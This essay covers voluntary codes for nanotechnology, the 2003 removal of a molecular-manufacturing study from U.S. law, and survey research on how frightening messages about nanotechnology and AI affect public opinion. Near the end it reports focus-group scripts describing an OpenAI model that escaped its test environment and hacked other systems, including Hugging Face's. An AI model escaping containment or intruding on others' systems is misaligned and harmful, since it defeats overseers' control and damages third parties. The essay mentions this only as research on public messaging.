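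None of this makes the rules bad. The same people had been describing the dangers since 1986, while many of their opponents denied that any existed, and Dyson thought the result, if anything, "a bit too cautious". The influence of advocacy is easier to see in their decision to restrict replicators but leave products largely unrestricted. Yet Reynolds wrote that the real problem was abuse rather than accident, and the 2006 draft identifies the main risk as what the factories would make, including cheap weapons in large quantities. Safeguards such as encrypted blueprints and dependence on a special vitamin do not help against weapons that do not copy themselves.

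Martine Rothblatt, a lawyer and entrepreneur whom Lewis quotes, made a related complaint in 2006 that nearly half the Guidelines dealt with self-replication, although they described it as unnecessary and uneconomic. Rothblatt preferred a treaty giving one international organisation the exclusive right to produce replicators. Lewis thought that escaped replicators were a "red herring", and that rules about self-replicating machinery distracted people from harder questions, such as how an intelligent system controlling the machinery would behave.

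There is little evidence that the Guidelines changed anyone's conduct. The Foresight Institute had wanted research sponsors to endorse and adopt them. Jacobstein conceded in his 2006 draft that discussing long-term risks and possible regulation "made acceptance difficult", though he believed the text had succeeded in educating researchers. The Guidelines did reach politicians. Merkle attached them to testimony in 1999, and their ideas appeared in the wording of a 2003 bill. But most nanotechnology researchers were making particles and coatings, so rules about replicators did not apply to their work.

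### Codes for nanomaterials

Companies that sold nanomaterials had workers who might inhale them, so a code for these companies would at least apply to existing products and workplaces. Three such codes appeared in 2007 and 2008. They dealt with how firms and laboratories should behave, while governments were asking firms for data through voluntary reporting schemes.

The chemical company DuPont and the campaign group Environmental Defense wrote the Nano Risk Framework together and launched it in Washington in June 2007. It sets out six steps for identifying, assessing and managing a material's risks from manufacture to disposal, and users are supposed to repeat the assessment as new data come in. DuPont made the procedure compulsory for all its work on nanomaterials. At the launch, a DuPont vice president described three cases in which the company had already used the framework and hoped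 it would help the industry avoid the troubles of biotechnology (Technology Law Source, *DuPont and Environmental Defense Launch Nano Risk Framework at Woodrow Wilson Center*, 2007).

One of the cases involved tiny iron particles for cleaning up polluted sites. Instrument Business Outlook reported that DuPont found it knew too little about some of the risks and would postpone testing until it had more data. DuPont had an interest in publicising this example, and might have waited anyway. Still, it is a specific decision by a named company to hold back a product, and supporters of the other codes can't point to one. DuPont adopted the rule behind the decision voluntarily, but for its employees the rule was an instruction from management.

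Evidence that others used the framework comes mostly from those who wrote it. Environmental Defense Fund (2008), the same group under its longer name, announced after a year that people in nearly 100 countries had downloaded the document more than 3,000 times, though they may have done so only out of curiosity. The announcement names one other company that was using the framework on its products, a start-up called Nanostellar, and reports that General Electric had endorsed it. Perhaps more important, Lloyd's of London had encouraged insurers to ask whether the projects they covered had followed it. Joy had proposed something similar in 2000. Insurers can make a voluntary rule expensive to ignore by refusing cover, but Lloyd's only encouraged its members to ask.

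In April 2007, before the final version came out, the ETC Group published an open letter calling the proposal "fundamentally flawed" and a tactic to delay proper regulation. According to Gale's *Labor/environmental coalition rejects nanotechnology treatise*, twenty organisations backed the letter, including Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and the United Steelworkers. They had refused to help draft the proposal on the grounds that even sceptical participation would lend it legitimacy. The letter calls the history of voluntary regulation "bleak" without giving examples. A group that stays away also cannot strengthen the text. But the worry about delay was reasonable, because a government under pressure to act can point to a respectable code as a reason to wait.

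In Britain the Royal Society, the fund manager Insight Investment and an industry association produced the Responsible NanoCode. The working group was much broader than the one at Monterey. It included BASF, Unilever, Tesco, a trade union, the consumer organisation Which? and several academics, including Drexler's critic Richard Jones. Greenpeace, which had signed the letter against DuPont's framework, also joined. The group agreed on seven principles, such as making a company's board accountable for its use of nanotechnology, protecting workers, and being open about the company's activities. Firms would comply or explain publicly why they did not.

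The Royal Academy of Engineering's *The Responsible NanoCode*, a response to the draft, argued that a voluntary code without penalties has power only if companies lose something by failing to comply, so there had to be a way to judge which companies complied. According to 3BL Media's *Nanotechnology businesses agree ethical guidelines*, the organisers planned to ask every nanotechnology business to sign up and, from 2009, to have an independent body compare companies' conduct with the principles.

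A pilot study followed. Simon Collinson of Cranfield University and colleagues reported in Labmate, a trade magazine, in 2010 that they had interviewed a range of organisations to test the scoring method. One executive told them that the exercise had helped the company focus on best practice. The researchers called the industry's acceptance of the code encouraging but did not say how many companies had adopted it, and they described it as a guide to expected behaviour that was never meant to be an auditable standard. The project then ran out of money. Hilary Sutcliffe, who had started the initiative, explains in SocietyInside's *The Responsible Nano Code (2007)* that Cranfield could not get any funding to continue and that proper support never came, despite "significant interest" from businesses and foundations. Businesses had been willing to help write the code, but neither they nor anyone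 else would pay for the part that involved checking.

The European Commission adopted its own code in 2008, for research rather than products. CORDIS's *Commission adopts code of conduct for responsible nano research* lists seven general principles, the first of which is that research should be comprehensible to the public and respect fundamental rights. *Responsibilisation phenomena*, a study in a European law journal, describes the code as an instrument for encouraging self-regulation and counts three major consultations about it between 2007 and 2011. In 2011 a consortium of institutes from several countries was still surveying codes and voluntary measures to help put the European one into practice, according to the NanoCode project's *Synthesis report on codes of conduct, voluntary measures and practices* (2011). The Commission was itself a large funder of research and could have used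 grants as the NIH had, but it instead invited member states to act on the code, and they were free to decline.

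## Why Congress dropped the molecular manufacturing study in 2003

In May 2003 the House of Representatives passed a nanotechnology bill that took several of its topics from the Foresight Guidelines and ordered a study of whether molecular manufacturing could work. By November Congress had dropped the study. The episode is the best available test of whether Drexler's side lost its funding because of a frightening image, because dated drafts and recorded speeches survive, and an official of the trade group that opposed the study later described what the group had done.

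### The clause in the House bill

Sherwood Boehlert, chairman of the House Science Committee, and Mike Honda, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, introduced the bill in February to give the NNI a basis in law. At a hearing in April, Christine Peterson of the Foresight Institute spoke mostly about benefits, such as pollution-free manufacturing, cheap space travel and the repair of damaged tissue. According to a summary of the hearing, she added that draft rules for avoiding accidents already existed.

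On 1 May, David Wu, an Oregon Democrat, proposed the study to the House Committee on Science, which agreed by voice vote. According to the committee's report on the bill, *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003), the National Academy of Sciences would have to describe the state of the technology, identify the main barriers and look for a consensus on whether molecular manufacturing was feasible. If it was, the academy would also estimate when commercial production might begin and recommend a research agenda. Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, added a separate study of "safe nanotechnology" that covered self-replicating machines, their release into nature, encryption and defensive technologies, all of which also appear in the Guidelines.

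The House passed the bill on 7 May by 405 votes to 19, according to NIH's *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003*. The margin is little evidence of support for the study, because members were voting on $2.4 billion of research money over three years. The debate in the Congressional Record (2003) suggests that few members championed the clause. Sherman mentioned molecular manufacturing and compared the technology's likely impact to that of nuclear weapons. In his statement, Wu praised a nanotechnology centre in Portland and another of his amendments, but did not mention the study he had proposed six days earlier.

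Still, fear of grey goo had not kept Drexler's proposal out of the bill, although *Prey* had been on sale for five months and the ETC Group had published *The Big Down* in January. Ralph Hall of Texas, the committee's senior Democrat, reminded the House how distrust had hurt nuclear power and genetically modified food, and concluded that scientists should investigate the risks openly.

### What the Senate passed

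The Senate's own bill, which came out of the Commerce Committee under John McCain of Arizona, ordered regular outside reviews of the federal programme but no study of molecular manufacturing. The American Institute of Physics noted in its comparison of the bills that the Senate version would set up two centres in place of the House bill's two studies.

Staff and members from both chambers then agreed on a common text before the Senate voted, according to Semiconductor Digest's *Senate approves nanotech bill; next stops* (2003). Because they settled the text informally, they did not have to publish the statement explaining their choices that a formal conference committee would have owed. The Senate passed the text by unanimous consent on 18 November, and the House accepted it two days later. President Bush signed the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act (2003) on 3 December.

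| | House bill, May 2003 | Act, December 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility study | Molecular manufacturing, including barriers, a timetable and a research agenda | "Molecular self-assembly", with no further instructions |
| Safety study | Self-replicating machines, their release into nature, encryption, defensive technologies, enhanced human intelligence, artificial intelligence, and the distribution of molecular manufacturing development | The same list without the distribution of molecular manufacturing development |
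| Deadline | Three years for feasibility, six for safety | Both in the first outside review, due in June 2005 |

In self-assembly, molecules arrange themselves into a structure without a machine to place them. Chemists had been using self-assembly for years, so Tim Harper and Paul Holister of Cientifica, a nanotechnology consultancy, ridiculed the idea of a government study on whether it was possible. Nanobot (2003), the blog of trade journalist Howard Lovy, quotes their guess that the drafters had meant Drexler's assemblers and chosen the wrong term. Lovy told them the wording was deliberate, and they later accepted this, according to a newsletter item reposted by the Foresight Institute.

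The change probably came before the last days of negotiation. On 13 November Nanobot reported that the House study was missing entirely from the Senate version and asked who had "axed" it. The programme's coordination office replied that a newer draft, dated 30 October, did include studies.

### What the Act paid for

The Act authorised nearly $3.7 billion over the four fiscal years from 2005 to 2008, according to *Wyden Nanotechnology Bill Signed into Law* (2003), from Senator Ron Wyden's office. The text in the Congressional Record divides the money among five agencies. The National Science Foundation could receive about $1.73 billion, the Department of Energy $1.46 billion, and the Environmental Protection Agency less than $25 million. An authorisation only permits spending, and the money depends on later budget votes. Senator Hillary Clinton warned that the bill alone would not add "an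 extra dime" to research.

Congress also required a research programme on ethical, legal and environmental questions, and told the new research centres to work on them. It ordered regular public discussions, such as citizens' panels, although the House committee had voted down such panels in May. That committee had also rejected a proposal to reserve five per cent of the money for research on social and ethical effects, and the Act sets aside no fixed share. The National Science Foundation set up two university centres for such research in 2005.

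One provision of the law requires the programme to consider how nanotechnology might help to develop artificial intelligence "which exceeds human capacity". This suggests that legislators were not trying to keep frightening subjects out of the law.

### The trade association's request

The NanoBusiness Alliance, founded in 2001, represented companies working on nearer-term nanotechnology. In Lovy's Semiconductor Digest column, *Nano re-created in business's image; is this the best of all futures?* (2004), the alliance's executive vice president, Nathan Tinker, recounts how its leaders told McCain's staff in autumn 2003 that the House bill's provisions on molecular manufacturing and self-replicating machines were troublesome. They wanted the government to concentrate on technologies with "relatively demonstrable market potential in the next 15 years or so". Tinker said people had been talking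 of a $5 million study, and asked what anyone would know at the end of it.

Tinker's account is good evidence because he was describing his own side's lobbying. It also undercut the alliance's president, Mark Modzelewski, who had ridiculed the idea that a "devious cabal" had pulled the work from the bill. The New Atlantis (2004) set the two accounts side by side. On the day of the Senate vote, Wyden, the Oregon Democrat who had co-written the bill, named the alliance among the amended bill's supporters.

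But Tinker described only the request, not what McCain's staff did with it. The version from McCain's committee did not contain the study, so his staff only had to keep their own text. The House negotiators were defending a clause that its sponsor had not mentioned in the floor debate. The study might have been dropped even without the alliance's request. The alliance also got only part of what it wanted, because the study of self-replicating machines survived.

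### Cost and scientific doubt

Tinker's $5 million figure looks too high. The Congressional Budget Office had estimated that the outside advice and studies in the House bill would together cost an average of about $700,000 a year, so a single $5 million study would have used about seven years of that money.

John Sununu, a New Hampshire Republican, had objected to the bill on similar grounds. He complained in the Senate debate, printed in the Congressional Record, that overlapping reports would take money from research. He also said the bill overemphasized the technology's possible dangers, which he called "remote and avoidable." Sponsors spent many hours accommodating him, and he may well have wanted fewer studies. But saving money would have been a reason to delete the clause, and the negotiators instead replaced it with a study of self-assembly, which also costs money. Someone accepted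 a feasibility study in the Act as long as it was not a study of molecular manufacturing.

Modzelewski gave scientific doubt as the reason. In Foresight Institute's *NanoBusiness Alliance spokesman attacks MNT*, he says that neither legitimate scientists nor, in the end, Congress had any interest in "Drexler's futuristic sci-fi notions". Smalley and others doubted that assemblers could work, which probably made the study easier to drop. The New Atlantis argued that critics so sure of their case should have welcomed a chance to prove it. A sceptic could reasonably reply that an official study gives an idea credibility it has not earned.

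Modzelewski's claim about Congress is weaker, because many members liked the futuristic ideas. Nick Smith of Michigan told the House in May about small rockets that would travel through the bloodstream. The Senate committee's bill defined nanotechnology as the ability to build large structures "atom-by-atom". On 20 November, as the House approved the text without the study, Michael Burgess of Texas looked forward to "an age of self-replication". These members seem to have believed they were already funding something like Drexler's technology, which would explain why they didn't insist on checking whether it was possible.

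### How much fear had to do with it

The House committee was certainly worried about public fear. Its report quotes an earlier academy review, which found that speculation about the technology, "a lot of it wildly uninformed", had begun to frighten people. In response, the committee asked for more research on the consequences and more public discussion.

The companies had a stronger reason to want less talk of replicators. Salon's *Nano Inc. vs. Nano Think*, published in the summer of 2003, suggested that they worried about losing investors and about a moratorium like the one the ETC Group had demanded. This was the reporter's interpretation, and Tinker later gave only commercial reasons. As a trade official, he might have preferred to be quoted on return on investment, so the fact that he didn't mention public alarm is weak evidence either way.

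The evidence that the White House sought the change is only circumstantial. Salon reported that Modzelewski had recently joined the nanotechnology group of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which gave the alliance a connection to the administration. Sununu told the Senate that the bill must not interfere with the administration's existing plans. Neither fact shows that anyone in the White House asked for the change, let alone did so to avoid frightening the public.

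The wording of the Act suggests that its negotiators were protecting a programme and an industry from a rival idea more than they were worried about public panic. They removed the phrase "molecular manufacturing" from both studies, but they kept the study of self-replicating machines and their release into nature, and moved it forward from the sixth year to the first review. If they had mainly wanted to keep grey goo out of the news, they would have dropped that study.

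Fear of grey goo could still have contributed indirectly by making respectable companies avoid Drexler's phrase. Modzelewski compared the work's supporters to drunks with imaginary bugs under their skin when he could have just called the work premature, which suggests that embarrassment played some part. But Tinker's commercial objection, that any product was more than fifteen years away, would have applied even if nobody had thought of grey goo.

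### The 2006 review

The loss of the clause did less damage than Drexler's supporters expected. The *Statement of Task* shows that the National Research Council, which carries out studies for the academy, took its instructions from the Act's section on outside review. Rather than simply note that molecules do assemble themselves, its committee discussed molecular manufacturing for four pages, under a heading about the feasibility of "site-specific chemistry for large-scale manufacturing".

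Open Philanthropy summarises the result as inconclusive. The committee identified no specific errors in Drexler's calculations, but it did not trust them as a forecast. It thought nobody could yet predict which reactions such a system could carry out, how fast or efficiently it would run, or how often it would make mistakes. The committee found his work hard to judge because it fell outside both ordinary science, which seeks new knowledge, and ordinary engineering, which designs things that people can build more or less immediately. It recommended funding experiments that would connect to the theoretical models.

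Drexler read the recommendation as support. In a summary that The New Atlantis reprinted and called fair, he wrote that his analysis rests on accepted science and that only experiments can settle the critical questions. The summary is accurate, but a cautious committee would make the same recommendation for almost any idea it could neither confirm nor refute.

The review was short and lacked the estimated date for commercial production and the detailed research agenda that the House clause called for. The House committee had written in its report that the academy might best handle such subjects through separate panels, so Drexler's side probably lost a dedicated panel and a longer report. It still got an official examination, which ended with a call for experiments.

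### Whether money followed

The scare had faded by 2006, but according to The New Atlantis, federal agencies had still not paid for any of the experiments by the end of 2009.

Jones, the physicist who wrote *Soft Machines*, disputed part of this in comments under the New Atlantis post. Many researchers had used probe microscopes to drive chemical reactions since IBM moved its xenon atoms, he wrote, and "no doubt" some of them had NNI money. The technique had proved harder and less useful than people had hoped. So federal agencies may have funded some work that Drexler could have used, though not a programme aimed at his factory.

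*Is a Lack of Government Funding Holding Back Molecular Nanotechnology?*, an article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, doubted that money was the obstacle. It pointed out that Moriarty, the Nottingham physicist, had won British funding for his experiments, and that Singularity University, a school devoted to the future that molecular manufacturing was supposed to help create, had raised money from Google and NASA during a financial crisis. The school is a poor comparison, because donors who pay for lectures are not choosing between research proposals. Moriarty's grant is better evidence, since it shows that a careful experimental proposal could succeed, at least in Britain, though one grant is far short of a programme.

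Jones told Open Philanthropy that about $150 million over ten years, or roughly one per cent of the NNI's annual funding each year, would significantly enlarge the field. He thought progress had been slow mainly because the science was hard, but he conceded that ambitious and uncertain proposals have trouble winning grants. That problem would also affect many projects that nobody associates with catastrophe.

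The best evidence that American politics was not decisive comes from other countries. Jones estimated that only a quarter to a third of the world's nanotechnology research took place in the United States, and that China, Korea and Japan did an unusually large part of the rest. He wrote that researchers there had no interest in the American quarrel. Any of these countries could have pursued assemblers without the NanoBusiness Alliance's approval, and a government that believed in them would have had a strong military reason to do so. The comparison isn't perfect, because some countries may have copied American priorities. But if assemblers went unfunded even where their advocate's reputation hardly mattered, his reputation is unlikely to be the main reason.

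No one can tell from the 2003 bill what would have happened if Drexler had chosen a different image from grey goo in 1986. The federal programme had excluded his proposal since the programme was announced in January 2000, before most of the public had heard of grey goo. But a less alarming reputation might have won him allies among the chemists and officials who planned it in the late 1990s. By the time Wu offered his amendment, the agencies had been dividing the money without Drexler for three years, and the companies that hoped to benefit had an association representing them in Washington.

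## What frightening messages did to public opinion, on nanotechnology and on AI

In 2003 the House committee worried about public fear of nanotechnology. A year later, the first national survey of Americans' hopes and fears about nanotechnology found little fear, and runaway machines came last among the risks it listed.

A frightening message can make people more worried, make them want more regulation, or change how much they trust the person delivering it. The results differ for each of these effects, although writers on the subject often treat them as one. Researchers have mostly measured worry.

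### The 2004 survey

Michael Cobb and Jane Macoubrie of North Carolina State University surveyed 1,536 American adults by telephone. Flagg (2005) summarised their results in *Nanotechnology and the Public*, a review of twenty studies for a network of science museums. In surveys of this kind, fewer than half of adults had heard of nanotechnology. Cobb and Macoubrie's respondents got an average of one out of three true-or-false questions right, which is below chance, presumably because many did not guess.

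Interviewers read respondents a definition and then asked for their opinions. About 57 per cent chose new ways to detect and treat disease as the most important of five benefits. Four in ten expected the benefits to outweigh the risks, and another four in ten expected the two to balance.

Interviewers also asked which of five risks it was most important to avoid. According to Foresight Institute's *U.S. Public Sensible About Nanotechnology* (2004), 32 per cent chose the loss of privacy to tiny surveillance devices, 24 per cent an arms race, 19 per cent nanoparticles building up in the body, and 14 per cent the loss of jobs. Only 12 per cent chose the uncontrolled spread of self-replicating nanobots, an option that described grey goo without using the term.

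A Washington Times editorial (2004) reported that 80 per cent of respondents were not worried about nanotechnology and about 70 per cent were hopeful. Flagg reports that Cobb's own later analysis found 74 per cent not worried and 83 per cent hopeful. The figures differ, but in both sets most respondents were not worried.

The risk question allowed only one answer, so someone who picked surveillance may also have been afraid of nanobots. Dietram Scheufele and Bruce Lewenstein avoided this problem in another telephone survey that year, of 706 adults, by asking whether people agreed with each risk separately. Some 60 per cent agreed that nanotechnology might cost people their privacy, and 16 per cent that it might lead to the uncontrollable spread of tiny self-replicating robots. The robots again came last, this time out of four risks.

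Christine Peterson of the Foresight Institute was delighted and said the institute's message, that deliberate abuse was a far bigger issue than nanobot accidents, had "come through loud and clear". This is hard to believe, since most respondents could not have said what nanotechnology was. They had just heard a list of risks and probably ranked them by what they already knew. Flagg notes that Americans in focus groups connected the privacy worry with the Patriot Act, the surveillance law passed after the September 2001 attacks.

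### The readers of *Prey*

Cobb and Macoubrie also asked about Crichton's novel. Eight per cent of respondents, about 120 people, had read it or talked about it, and this did not significantly predict how they weighed risks against benefits. With so few people, the survey could have missed a modest effect, but it is very unlikely to have missed a large one.

Flagg's review includes two other attempts to trace the influence of frightening stories. Joachim Schummer looked at which books Amazon's customers bought together in 2004 and found no direct link between *Prey* and any non-fiction book, so the novel does not seem to have led its readers to learn more. In 2001, William Bainbridge asked 3,909 internet volunteers whether they agreed with a statement, echoing Joy's essay, that the technologies of the 21st century were threatening to make humans an endangered species. Fewer than one in ten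 agreed. People who volunteer for an internet survey on nanotechnology probably like technology more than most, so the share of the whole public that agreed may have been higher.

European opinion of nanotechnology became more favourable during the years of greatest alarm. In 2001, 29 per cent of people in the European Union expected nanotechnology to improve their way of life. By 2005, after the novel *Prey*, the call for a moratorium and the headlines about Prince Charles, about half did, and "don't know" answers had fallen from 53 to 40 per cent. The questions asked in the two years were similar but not identical.

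Most Americans, meanwhile, still heard very little about nanotechnology. Awareness was low in the 2006 survey that McCray cites, and it had not improved a year later. The share who had "heard a lot" was 6 per cent, down from 10, according to EPA's *Public Involvement Network News*. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Nanotech and Synbio* (2008) reported that almost half of adults had still heard nothing at all in 2008.

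### What information did to opinions

These surveys alone can't show how a warning changes opinion. Cobb tested this with an experiment in the 2004 survey, in which some respondents heard extra information about risks or benefits before giving their views. *Framing Effects on Public Opinion about Nanotechnology* (Cobb, 2005) reports consistent but modest effects. Descriptions of specific risks and benefits moved people more than general claims about the merits of science. According to Flagg, hearing about health risks made people less hopeful and hearing about health benefits made them less angry, but no opinion of this kind moved by more than about ten percentage points. People who heard about risks thought nanotechnology riskier, but still did not think that the risks outweighed the benefits.

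About half of Americans had little trust in the industry's business leaders to minimise risks to people, but the share was about three quarters among those who heard about risks other than health risks. If Flagg's rounded figures are right, a short warning damaged the reputation of companies more than that of the technology.

Dan Kahan of Yale Law School suspected that the average opinion of nanotechnology hid people moving in opposite directions. Promoters had noticed that people who knew more about nanotechnology liked it more, and hoped that support would grow as knowledge spread. Kahan thought they had cause and effect reversed. In a 2008 press release, *Nanotechnology: To Know It Is Not Necessarily To Love It*, he said that people who are enthusiastic about technology hear about new technologies first.

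In *Affect, Values, and Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues had already reported a survey experiment with 1,850 people, concluding that "affect", a quick feeling that something is good or bad, largely drove views of nanotechnology's risks. This was the first of three studies that Kahan's group carried out with the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies (2009), the Washington body that Maynard advised. In *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology*, published in Nature Nanotechnology, they tested how people reacted to balanced information about risks and benefits. People interpreted the same facts to suit their values, so those with individualist, pro-business outlooks tended to find them reassuring and those with egalitarian outlooks tended to find them worrying. The information did not bring their views closer together or make people generally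 more favourable to nanotechnology.

This result casts doubt on the view that a fair summary of the evidence is the remedy for a frightening image. It does not show that warnings are futile or that experts should keep quiet about risks. Cobb later worked on a national survey about using nanotechnology in medicine and to enhance human abilities. NC State reported that mentioning risks along with benefits raised support among people who had heard of nanotechnology and lowered it slightly among people who had not.

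### Scientists' picture of the public

Grey goo seems to have changed scientists' expectations of the public more than it changed public opinion. The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Reality and science fiction* (2006) reported that engineering professors at the University of Pennsylvania were still describing stories like *Prey* as a problem for researchers, two years after the Cobb and Macoubrie survey. Smalley had based his view of the public on schoolchildren's essays. Officials who feared a backlash on the scale of the one against GM food were also guessing about public opinion, and the polls did not support their guess.

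The guess had some basis. The image had reached some people, since members of Canadian and American focus groups in 2005 understood nanotechnology to involve "tiny machines", though few said that the machines would eat people. Before *Prey* came out, nobody had asked a representative sample of Americans which nanotechnology risks they feared, so a brief scare in the winter of 2002 could have faded before Cobb's interviewers telephoned.

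### Whether extinction warnings crowd out present harms

Some critics of AI warnings worry more about distraction than panic. They argue that talk of human extinction, which became prominent with a public statement by scientists and company heads in 2023, draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses before collecting the data. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June 2024, had 4,800 Americans. Participants saw five headlines with opening paragraphs about either extinction, present harms, or AI's benefits, except for a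 control group that saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the New York Times to keep the style constant.

The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Concern about present harms did not fall consistently, and people still rated those harms as more likely than extinction. In the first experiment, the extinction headlines also raised ratings of AI's capability to cause present harms by 0.18 points.

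One result did suggest that reading about extinction distracts people from present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference just missed statistical significance once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses. They repeated the test with the larger third sample and found a difference of 0.11 in the opposite direction, too small to distinguish from chance. The distraction effect is probably nonexistent or small at the level of individual readers.

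But the critics' complaint was partly about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of how people come to see AI systems as human, notes that the experiments do not show how talk of extinction affects official agendas, research funding and regulators' attention. A person can worry about two things at once, but a committee can hold only so many hearings and a funder has a fixed budget. The Greenpeace campaigner who thought ten years had been lost to the argument over nanotechnology was describing this kind of effect, which a survey of readers would not detect.

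### Longer and stronger warnings

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 97 Americans before and after they read a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks. They used Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit an effect than no effect. The data fit a decline in people's view of AI's impact on society about 147,000 times better than no change, and a decline in their confidence in safety testing about 37 times better. The result was inconclusive for people's views on whether humans might lose control of AI, the main subject of such warnings.

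This analysis had no comparison group for the packet's readers. The researchers also asked different questions about safety testing before and after people read the packet, in a fixed order, so some of the apparent loss of confidence could come from the questions. If the loss is real, frightening people to win support for compulsory tests may also persuade them that tests do not work.

The main part of the experiment is relevant to Drexler's advice to choose duller names. Another 718 people read neutral articles about AI, in versions that either described the systems in human terms ("how they think") or did not. The wording made little or no difference to their views. Hou and colleagues suggest that what a text reports matters more than its style, at least after one reading. A name like "grey goo" may work differently, since it is easy to repeat and journalists can put it in a headline.

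A live event can change people's views more than a packet of articles. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked 89 people the same questions before and after a Harvard event in March 2026 about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book whose title states its argument. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would kill or severely disempower humanity rose from 50 to 70 per cent. Among people who knew little about the subject, 60 per cent raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. Among self-described experts, nobody raised theirs and 20 per cent lowered it. The audience had chosen to come, and already gave far higher estimates than the general public does. Still, the contrast between newcomers and experts suggests that an effective public warning can fail to move the specialists whom Drexler most needed to persuade.

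### Which warnings move people to act

Campaigners want people to act as well as worry, and several now argue against leading with extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 messages on six themes with 1,063 Americans in October 2025. In each of 15 questions, respondents picked the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs did best, those about children also did well, and those about extinction came last overall.

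The researchers work for organisations that campaign on AI or study its future. Their method ranks messages against one another, so one of the six themes must come last even if all of them would persuade people. The ranking shows which messages people found compelling, but not whether any of them changed anyone's mind.

A British trial came closer to measuring behaviour. *extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), a post by a technology entrepreneur on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that the research group Social Change Lab randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different AI harms, then measured their willingness to act. Environmental harms scored 100 on the resulting index, job losses 58 and extinction 14. These scores seem to be relative to the top scorer, not percentages of people who would act. By the end, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real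 petition for AI regulation.

Messages about jobs ranked first in the American ranking but came well behind messages about environmental harms in the British trial. The two studies covered different countries, but they also asked different questions, and people can find a message about jobs compelling without seeing anything to do about it. Trippenbach and colleagues noticed the same thing in their focus groups, where people cared about jobs but often saw retraining as their own responsibility.

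An account of a real incident may persuade people when forecasts do not. The American research firm Engagious ran focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women in July and August 2026, using dials to record their reactions from moment to moment. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the July script relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, and failed to make catastrophe plausible to conservatives. For August, the firm replaced the warnings with an account of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked into other systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. Many participants were horrified, and the future risks no longer struck them as fearmongering.

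The August script also differed in admitting that the risk sounded like science fiction and in replacing a weak argument about AI making people stupid with one about AI being dehumanising. Engagious reports no figures, and focus groups are too small to represent the country. Still, the finding is plausible, and AI differs here from grey goo, for which Drexler never had an incident to describe.

### Support for regulation without fear

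People can want a technology regulated without being afraid of it. According to the surveys in Flagg's review, about half of Americans in 2005 wanted more government regulation of nanotechnology, and they did not want that regulation to be voluntary. The year before, about three quarters had not been worried about nanotechnology.

The same gap appears for AI. Participants in Engagious's July groups supported six specific policies, such as government testing and a compulsory "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports an online poll of 1,007 likely voters that June, in which 56 per cent were more concerned than excited about AI and 18 per cent were more excited than concerned. Among those aged 18 to 34, only 41 per cent were more concerned than excited, but 77 per cent wanted Congress to address the risk of losing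 control of AI.

The institute favours regulation, and its own figures show how much wording affects support. Support for federal oversight ranged from 59 per cent for national-security testing to 78 per cent for mandatory standards when the only alternative was no regulation. An "off switch" for the most powerful systems got 86 per cent, but respondents were simply agreeing or disagreeing with a statement that mentioned no drawbacks. Support for banning local data centres fell from 57 to 38 per cent when the alternative changed from data centres with no AI rules to data centres with safeguards. Respondents preferred government-led standards to company-led ones by 62 to 24 per cent, and required reviews of the most capable models to voluntary ones by 65 to 22. Margins this wide would probably remain even if the questions were worded less favourably to regulation.

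*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 2,142 Americans in which negative messages about AI's effect on the environment increased support for regulation and positive ones reduced it. The messages were about energy use and similar harms, so the experiment provides little evidence about catastrophe framing.

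It is unclear whether three years of extinction warnings have made the public more worried. Trippenbach and colleagues report that concern about losing control of AI has held steady at around 60 per cent across various polls. The forum post, citing survey work by the Seismic Foundation, where some of the same researchers work, puts the figure at 36 per cent, down from 67 per cent two years earlier. Differences in the questions asked probably explain much of the gap. Neither figure is evidence that the warnings have produced a lasting rise in concern.

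### Trust in the speaker

The surveys offer the least evidence on Drexler's complaint that his warning had lost him the respect of other scientists. The nanotechnology surveys measured whether people trusted scientists (about three quarters of Americans thought the technology was in safe hands with them) or business leaders, but not whether a frightening warning made people trust the person giving it less.

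In the AI research, company heads were fairly convincing messengers to liberals in the Engagious groups and unconvincing to conservatives, although the firm did not test the same warning from other speakers. Brodeur and colleagues found that it made minimal difference whether a scientist or a journalist delivered the message. *Public Opinion and the Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) used a 2023 national survey that measured trust in government, trust in AI companies and perceived risk separately. People who trusted the government were more favourable to regulation, and people who trusted AI companies were less so.

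These studies all examine the general public, but Drexler's complaint was about specialists. To test it, researchers could give specialists in a neighbouring field the same technical argument, with or without a catastrophic scenario, and ask them to judge its author's competence. The experiment would be inexpensive, and more relevant to AI researchers who warn of extinction than another poll of voters.

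### From opinions to policy

Nearly all of these results measure attitudes, usually within minutes of people reading something. The signatures in the British trial are a record of action, though signing takes only a few seconds. Hoes and Gilardi also asked people whether they would sign a petition and whether they supported AI policies, but the main results in their article cover only people's ratings of the risks.

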